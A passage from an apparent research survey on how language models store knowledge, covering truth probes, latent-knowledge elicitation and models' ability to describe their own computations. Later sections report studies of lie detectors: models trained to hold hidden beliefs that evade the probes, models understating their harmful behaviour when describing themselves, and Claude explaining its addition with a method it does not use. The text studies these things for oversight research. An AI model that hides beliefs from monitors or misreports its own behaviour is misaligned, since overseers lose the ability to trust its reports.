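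Storing facts in weights also has a practical advantage, because context space is limited. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a coding assistant remembered the details of long conversations about software. The assistant answered 90.1% of questions with the full conversation in context, but only 36.8% after three rounds of summarising the conversation and adding new work. Training on many paraphrased question-and-answer pairs about the conversations, with nothing in context, gave 80.4%. The test mostly measured whether the model kept the facts, and the training material resembled the questions, so the result is about storage more than reuse.

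### Context as the store, weights as the reader

These comparisons suggest that the context is the declarative store and the weights are the general process that reads it, as in McCarthy's design but with a trained network in place of the theorem prover. The best evidence is that the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models in *ImplicitHop* combined up to three facts at least 94% of the time when the prompt gave the facts under invented names. The models can't have known these facts beforehand, and 16 decoy chains with the same relations made guessing hard.

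However, models can also fail to combine facts that are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tended to guess when the prompt contained distracting premises. The prompts in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) gave the birth years of three people, matched three new names to those people by shared birth year, and asked when one of the newly named people was born. Models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing. In *ImplicitHop*, with six facts to join, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two models scored at chance.

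These failures don't refute the division, because early theorem provers also struggled when given many facts, and nobody doubted that their stores were declarative. A more serious problem is that the reader's performance depends on what the sentences are about. A prover treats "glon" and "dog" alike, but when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, Gemini became much worse at reversing facts in its context. *ImplicitHop* found a similar effect with six-step chains. The models scored between 36% and 71% when the prompt used real names. The weights were supplying facts as well as reading the prompt.

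The division is only approximate, since the context and the weights can each supply both procedural and declarative knowledge. A context can teach a procedure through worked examples without stating the rule. The weights contain facts that models can use in ways that no training text spelled out, as the answers about Nadia's programming language show.

The weights often fail to pass a recalled fact on to the next step of the computation. Writing the fact down first avoids this problem, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's table, but only if the model can recall something relevant to write. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could recall the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. It could go backwards in the Bible by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This method doesn't work for the novel because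 its sentences aren't numbered.

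## Probing a network for beliefs

A model's answers are an imperfect guide to what it knows, because it may fail to use a fact that its weights contain, or repeat a sentence that it has only memorised. A person could have printed out and read the sentences in McCarthy's advice taker, but researchers studying a network usually train a probe to read its activations. Probes often work well, but it is hard to tell what a successful probe has detected.

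### Information, truth and use

Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Its activations contain information about the sentence, so an observer with the right decoder could work out that it mentions Rome, and perhaps that it is false. The network represents the sentence as false only if it also has an internal mark for falsehood and has attached it to this sentence. Even then, the mark might not affect what the network does next.

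Chalmers notes that philosophical theories of mental content rely mostly on two of these ideas. Under an information principle, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around. Under a use principle, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. A probe tests only the information principle, so researchers often combine it with an intervention. In Chalmers's example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could tell from the activations whether a black tile was on a given square. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This showed that the network relied on what the probe was reading, which the probe's correlation alone had not shown.

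### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers feed a model many sentences that they have labelled true or false, and record the activations at one layer for each. A linear probe then computes

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations, θ is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and *b* is another learned number. The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that scores a key in an MLP layer. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so the probe gives a probability that the sentence is true. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. If one direction separates true from false sentences on many subjects, researchers call it a truth direction.

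The probe must be tested on sentences that weren't used to train it. With 300 training sentences and 4,000 activations, some direction will almost always separate the training sentences perfectly by label, even if the labels are random.

A network with only two activations shows why high accuracy on new sentences is still not enough. The first activation is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the sentence mentions things that usually go together, such as Paris and France, and −2 if it doesn't. A simple way to choose θ is to subtract the average activations for the false sentences from the average activations for the true ones. If we train on the first two sentences in the table, θ is (2, 4). If we train on all four, it is (2, 0).

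| Sentence | Activations | Score after training on plain sentences | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

A positive score means "true". The first probe would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one, because it relies mainly on which words go together. Its success on plain sentences would show only that someone can decode the right answer from the activations.

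Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported a failure of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They found that probes Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to detect true statements did not generalize to statements containing the word "not". A probe that detected the model's own judgement of truth should have handled negation, at least in sentences the model itself could judge.

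### Transfer tests and interventions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined whether better data would fix the problem. They wrote simple, uncontroversial sentences on subjects such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions, and longer sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or". They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

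Marks and Tegmark chose where to probe by comparing the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada" with the false one about Chicago. As in causal tracing, they copied activations from the run on the true sentence into the run on the false one and checked whether the model switched its verdict from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Some of the influential activations were at the end of the sentence, including the full stop. The model apparently gathers information about the whole sentence there, so they trained their probes on those activations.

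In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, which share neither subject nor wording with them. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as the table above shows. True and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-weight model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-weight model. The larger model therefore seems to represent something more general than which numbers look right together.

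A probe might still be detecting probable text rather than truth. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on plain translation sentences, where true sentences tend to be probable, but worse than chance on some other sets. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that ending makes the sentence false.

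For the intervention, they shifted the activations of false sentences along the probe's direction and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". They did the reverse for true sentences. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated the altered sentences just like genuine ones of the other kind. The test sentences were always Spanish translations. These are the scores for the 13-billion-weight model, with the effect on false sentences first:

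| Training sentences | Direction from logistic regression | Direction from subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |

Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a probe, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. If another feature overlaps with truth, the boundary tilts to avoid it, and the direction may not be the one the network uses. Subtracting one group's average from the other's avoids some of this tilt. The two methods' directions classified the Spanish sentences about equally well but had very different effects on the model.

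The last row casts doubt on the claim that these interventions isolate truth, because a direction that came from text with no factual content changed the model's verdicts nearly as much as some truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are closely linked in the translation sentences, but they leave the question open. They also point out that because their sentences are uncontroversial, they can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

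Better data and larger models fixed most of the failure on sentences containing "not", at least for short factual sentences. These experiments don't show where a truth direction comes from, and its origin affects whether it is a sign of stored statements.

### A procedure for judging statements

A network might have a truth direction because it stores a list of true statements and compares each sentence with the list, or because it computes a true-or-false verdict for each sentence while processing it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that does the latter and traced how it works.

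Each sequence in their training text paired two facts that were either both true or both random. In everyday terms, a sequence might say that the capital of France is Paris and that Churchill was British. If the first fact is wrong, the second probably is too, so the model can predict the second better if it judges whether the first is true. Real text has a weaker pattern of the same kind. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the events mentioned as definitely not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

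With simplified numbers, the model judges "capital of France: Paris" as follows:

1. When it reads the subject, attention adds 1 in the direction for the remembered answer, "Paris", and subtracts 1 in the direction for "capital of France".
2. When it reads the stated answer, attention does the opposite. It adds 1 for the subject that goes with that answer and subtracts 1 for the answer itself.
3. Here the two contributions cancel. If the stated answer were "Rome", four pieces would remain: plus "Paris", minus "capital of France", plus "capital of Italy" and minus "Rome". Together they have length 2.
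4. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. Suppose the vector also contains a constant part of size 1. After the true statement, nothing else remains and the constant part stays at 1. After the false one, the total length is √5, so the constant part shrinks to about 0.45.

A probe that reads the constant part can now distinguish true statements from false ones, although that part has nothing to do with France. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the next fact after a true statement. In a version where 99% of the training sequences were true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

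Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that large models use exactly this mechanism and offer it as a proof of concept, but they found some matching behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The model assigned the right answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations along the truth direction raised the probability again.

In the toy model, the weights store facts as associations between subjects and answers, and the truth direction carries only the result of a comparison. The direction resembles the red line a word processor draws under a misspelt word, which looks the same whether the program checked a list of words or applied spelling rules. A truth direction is therefore evidence that a network has a procedure for judging statements, but it doesn't show what form the underlying knowledge takes. The network is like the second chess program in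 the earlier table, which held no statement of its policy in memory but produced one during play.

This limits what people can learn from a truth probe. They can find out how the model classifies a sentence only by supplying that sentence, whereas the owner of a database can list every entry. Changing the direction also changes how the model classifies statements about all subjects at once, so it can't correct a single fact. However, the toy model learned its associations to predict answers, and later uses the same associations to check answers that someone else has stated.

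Some probes extract something closer to a statement. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses three probes on a model's activations. One picks out names, another picks out countries, and the third determines which name belongs with which country. Together they can produce entries such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). But the input had just stated where Greg lives, so this is knowledge in context. The result shows that activations can briefly hold something with the structure of a statement, but not that the weights do.

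### Knowledge that a model does not express

Marks and Tegmark knew which of their sentences were true. Probes would be most useful where people don't know the answer, or where the model's answers don't reflect what it has learned. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) calls the second case hidden factual knowledge, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that researchers can decode latent knowledge from a model. However, a truth probe tests only whether the model recognises an answer that someone has supplied. A person who can't recall a composer's name may still pick it out of a list, so a model that recognises an answer it doesn't give isn't necessarily withholding it.

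Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) named the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Suppose an AI system detects faults in bridges from vibrations that no engineer can interpret. If engineers train a probe on bridges whose condition they know, it might learn to read either the system's own estimate or what an engineer would conclude. Both would fit the training data, because they agree on every bridge the engineers can judge, but they may disagree when only the system has detected a fault.

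Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that ends with "Yes", *x*⁺, and one that ends with "No", *x*⁻. They recorded the model's activations for both, and subtracted the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe couldn't just detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

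[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
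| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows score equally well although they give opposite answers, so the method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false to the groups was more accurate.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In another test, each prompt began with wrongly answered questions, meant to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most models weren't misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. In that case at least, the activations still contained right answers that the model was no longer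 giving.

### Other features that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes–no property of the questions can be consistent in this way too. For example, *h* could be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*, the first term becomes [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is zero. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero, and a probe that detects only whether the number of letters is even gets a perfect score.

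The proof shows that such probes exist. It doesn't show that a linear probe on real activations can be one of them, or that training would find one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of which used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

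A more realistic version inserted a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her opinion on the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer and the rest predicted the right topic, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

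Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still there. The methods without labels had instead found the most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the second experiment has another explanation, since the probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text. Their broader worry doesn't depend on that experiment. Representing what various people believe would help a model predict text written by people. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more logical requirements to the objective would not exclude them.

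Probes trained without labels can't distinguish the model's view from Alice's. Labels help only where people already know the answers, and a probe trained on them may pick up the beliefs of the people who wrote them instead of the model's.

### What a belief would have to be

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers need an agreed standard before they can say that a probe has found a belief. Economists can give people a financial reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely expects 84 cents for announcing 0.8, and only 80 cents for claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and nothing suggests that it would want it. But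 researchers can examine and alter everything inside the model, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

They also answer the objection that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. What a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and forming true beliefs was one way to do that.

They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

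- **Accuracy.** Its verdicts should mostly be right, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts should fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing its output.

Marks and Tegmark's probes show that a probe can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. In LLaMA-2 13B, the probe that logistic regression trained on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. It did well on accuracy and, over those two subjects, on uniformity. But shifting the activations along its direction barely changed the model's verdicts (0.07 and 0.13), so it largely failed on use. The direction found from the difference between the averages for likely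 and unlikely text strongly affected the model's verdicts but did not classify statements reliably. The probes that tracked Alice were coherent, in the limited sense that CCS requires, but inaccurate.

A belief can meet all four conditions without being knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) collects five philosophical definitions of knowledge and works out what each would require of a language model.

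| Philosopher | What knowing a proposition requires | What this would mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | It is true and believed, along with whatever follows from it | The model is confident of the proposition and its consequences, and of nothing that contradicts it |
| Nozick | It is true, believed and justified | The model can also give sound reasons, or researchers can trace the belief to suitable training text |
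| Williamson | Knowledge is basic and has no simpler ingredients | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Zagzebski | The belief comes from intellectual virtue | The process that led to the belief aims only at the truth |
| Austin | The belief supports correct and relevant predictions | The model is probably right about the relevant consequences |

Most research on language models, including Petroni's test, checks only whether the model gives the true answer, but Sartwell's definition also requires the consequences. Tests of ripple effects after an edit come closer to Austin's definition. The "knowledge bank" definition is nearest to a declarative store, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found such a bank inside a language model. It was also the least popular definition in their survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Of the philosophers,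 84% rejected it, and 54% said that today's models don't know anything, against 11% who said that they do. Computer scientists were almost evenly split on whether today's models know anything.

Sartwell's definition, the strictest, gives odd results. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama 3 8B, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not. These answers contradict each other, so the model doesn't know on Sartwell's definition that platypuses are mammals. It does know on Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all of the time. Austin's definition seems better here, since many people would give the same three answers, and we would say that they had overlooked an exception.

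### Lies under role-play and after training

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes in harder conditions, where a model produces falsehoods itself instead of reading them. The study had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tried eight probes from earlier research on 8,916 of their human-reviewed answers. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character.

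The last detail matters because, when an honest assistant is compared with a lying character, a probe can succeed by detecting the character, or the instruction to play one, without detecting any falsehood. Keeping the same character throughout removes that clue. The problem is much like the one with Alice, and here it affects probes that researchers built to catch lies. None of this contradicts Marks and Tegmark, who limited their claims to plain factual statements and set aside cases where a model is told to answer wrongly.

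Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared two ways of getting a model to say what it doesn't believe: prompting it to lie, for a wide range of reasons, and training it to hold a hidden belief that contradicts what it says. Cooney trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and checked that each belief appeared in the model's written reasoning and carried over to tasks outside its training. The comparison used four detectors: two probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a second language model that read the written reasoning.

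All four detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. On the models with trained-in beliefs, both probes and the probability classifier got much worse. A new probe that Cooney trained on follow-up questions kept the most signal. Only the detector that read the reasoning still worked well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers, where guessing would give 0.5. Part of that advantage comes from the experiment's design, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs, which favoured models whose beliefs could be read there.

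## Whether a model can state what it has learned

People can also find out what a language model has learned by asking it, but whether a system can state its knowledge is separate from whether it stores that knowledge as statements. A database can contain the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" but have no command for printing it. Conversely, a chess program that searches millions of positions could display "I like to control the centre" after every move, though nothing inside it corresponds to that remark.

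In this section, a piece of knowledge is statable if the system can put it into words when asked, and would have given a different answer if it had learned something different. The second condition excludes the chess program's remark, which would appear no matter how the program played.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing any working. They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features, many of which a person can interpret, and followed which features influenced the answer. For 36 + 59, two paths run side by side:

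1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much like an entry in a memorised addition table.
3. The two results combine. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

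The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model computed the sum in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying method.

So the model has know-how, but it describes a different method from the one it uses. Its statement correctly describes school arithmetic, and a person who followed it would get 95. But the statement doesn't help produce the model's answer, so it fails Smith's condition that a stored statement must help to cause the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, whereas it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments made its sums correct. Nothing in training made the two agree, so a model that added in some third way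 would probably have given the same explanation.

The model can't describe its last-digit feature, but it can use the feature in many contexts. The feature is also active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 made the model predict 1998. This piece of procedure is therefore reusable, a property that McCarthy claimed for statements.

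The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute layers imitate the model imperfectly. The case shows that a model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, but one sum doesn't show how often this happens.

### Facts that no training text stated

Many texts explain how to carry the 1, so a model that explains it may be repeating what it has read. To test whether models can state something they have not read, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned them on examples that each revealed a little about a hidden fact. In one task, they gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify Paris just from a close neighbour.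 They did the same for four other cities.

Afterwards they asked the model which city the code name stood for, with none of the distances in its context and no written reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answer was right 56% of the time. The models also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong choices came from neighbouring countries. The other four tasks varied the kind of hidden fact:

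| What GPT-3.5 saw in training | What it had to state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with code names, such as *x* + 14 | Each function's definition | Succeeded on most simple functions and struggled with more complex ones |
| Single flips of biased coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but its probabilities distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
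| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |
| Outputs from two functions without names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |

The researchers compared most scores with a baseline that used the same kind of question about a different code name, so a model had to use what it had learned and couldn't do well just by favouring "Paris" or "*x* + 14". GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given.

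In the earlier comparisons, models reasoned better from facts in their context than from facts in their weights, but here GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its context than after fine-tuning. Each example contained very little information, and the model couldn't write out its reasoning, so it would have had to combine many observations at once. Distinguishing the two coin biases with 90% confidence, for example, requires at least 122 flips.

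The models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, even though they had seen only the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not prevent this because the functions were simple and the models had already learned to invert them in pretraining. The code names may also have helped by giving training something to attach the hidden fact to. The unnamed functions tested that idea, and the models scored poorly on them.

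A definition such as "*x* + 14" describes which answers the model gives, not how it computes them. A model could state the definition correctly and still get 36 + 14 by estimating the sum's size and looking up its last digit. The experiment therefore shows that a model can state a rule it learned through practice, but not that it can describe the steps it carries out.

### Descriptions of a model's own tendencies

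In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues asked a similar question about behaviour. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they fine-tuned models to show particular tendencies, such as making risky decisions. When they asked the risk-taking model how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions that gave randomly chosen levels of importance to different attributes of the options. The model could then accurately report how much importance it gave each attribute, without seeing its own choices.

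A simple mechanism may explain the first result. Bozoukov and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a single rank-one change to one layer was enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations had the same effect. If training in effect adds a constant push towards "risk", the push could make both risky choices and the words "risk-seeking" more likely. The description and the behaviour would then have a common cause, as in Davies's account of tacit knowledge, and the model would not need to observe itself.

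This would also explain why the ability is fragile. A constant push can't easily represent a tendency that appears only after a certain trigger, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that self-descriptions get worse in such cases. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the ability, which Betley's group found, as unreliable, and trains an additional set of weights to make fine-tuned models report what they have learned.

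Without such training, a model's account of itself may apply equally well to other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models gave stable descriptions of themselves, but the descriptions were similar across models and predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own. Models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, compared with when they were asked the same questions about a generic agent. These descriptions mostly fail the second condition for being statable, since a model with different habits would have described itself in much the same way. The fine-tuned models may have done better because training had just given them one strong and unusual tendency.

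Training can improve self-prediction. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. However, the fine-tuning in *Strangers to Themselves* also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict, so a model could end up accurately describing how it used to behave.

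### The activations that a model can put into words

All these experiments rely on a model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for the activations that make such answers possible. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation vector tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text:

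1. Take the vector *h* at one layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the model's final vectors at that position and later ones. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average, *J*, leaves out effects that are peculiar to one text.
3. Multiply *h* by *J*, rescale the result, and convert it into word scores with *U*, the table that the model itself uses after its last layer:

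scores = *U* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Each word thus has its own direction in the activations. A vector's J-space component is the part that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically at most 25. This component accounts for no more than about a tenth of the variation in the activations. It contains meaningful words only in the middle layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

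Changing the directions that the lens finds changes what the model reports, which is expected because the lens looks for directions that affect output. Changing them also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down, which is more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers swapped the vector's strengths in the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that strengths of 3 and 0.5, for example, would become 0.5 and 3. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

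To check whether these directions are special, they also found the patterns for the unspoken middle step without using the lens, and split each pattern into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which makes up most of the pattern, did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when the researchers held the J-space component at its original values.

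Much of a model's processing takes place outside the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for the language of the passage, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect an inserted French sentence.

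The model can also track the length of a line of text without representing it in its J-space. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". After a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65", but the same swap had no effect on where it broke the lines. So the model can use information in a skill without putting it in a form it can state, and can put it in that form when a question requires it.

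Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position had little effect on judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest version of this removal cut accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the written text held the intermediate results instead.

For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. A model may therefore be able to state a result without being able to state the method that produced it. However, the lens works one token at a time and lists concepts without the relations between them. It also misses some of what the model can state, so it only roughly separates the processing a model can state from the rest.

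### Translating activations into sentences

Other methods produce whole sentences from activations. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, which replace some of the words in its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples and then used them, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of the original models.

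An oracle's answers need another check before they can be trusted. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In the paper's own tests, some oracles' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right, as earlier research had found for language models in general. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words.

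Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method with a check built into its training. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector *z* into a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. The closer its attempt *ẑ* comes, the better the description scores. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the score as

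score = −2 · (1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

where cos is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, a cosine of 0.9 scores −0.2, and an unrelated vector scores about −2.

A good score shows that the description carries information about the vector, but some of its claims may still be false. The verbaliser could score well by copying the text the model had been reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an earlier method of labelling activation directions, which judged a label by how well it predicted when the direction would be active. This test can't distinguish a label for what a direction does from a label for something that tends to occur with it.

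In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore used tasks with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that was missing from its direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so one model may easily state knowledge that another can't.

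Another of their tests was closer to the addition case. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A second model then had to work this out from a description of Qwen's activations. Performance rose early in training but didn't improve with further training or with changes that helped on other tasks. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

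They also checked whether descriptions of Qwen's activations on mathematics problems mentioned a technique. A second model judged only whether the technique was plausible for the problem and the answer. "Carried the 1" would pass that check for 36 + 59, though it would wrongly describe how Claude adds those numbers. To reduce false claims about the text, they added a reward for claims that a judge could verify. This helped when used briefly, but longer use made the descriptions vague.

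### Which kinds of learned knowledge are statable

The evidence that models can state what they have learned is strongest for facts. Models can state facts that appeared in varied wording in their training text, and they can sometimes state a fact or simple rule that they had to infer from many examples. They can also report some intermediate results of a computation when a question calls for them. They can sometimes describe strong tendencies that fine-tuning has just added, but their descriptions of their ordinary habits are mostly generic.

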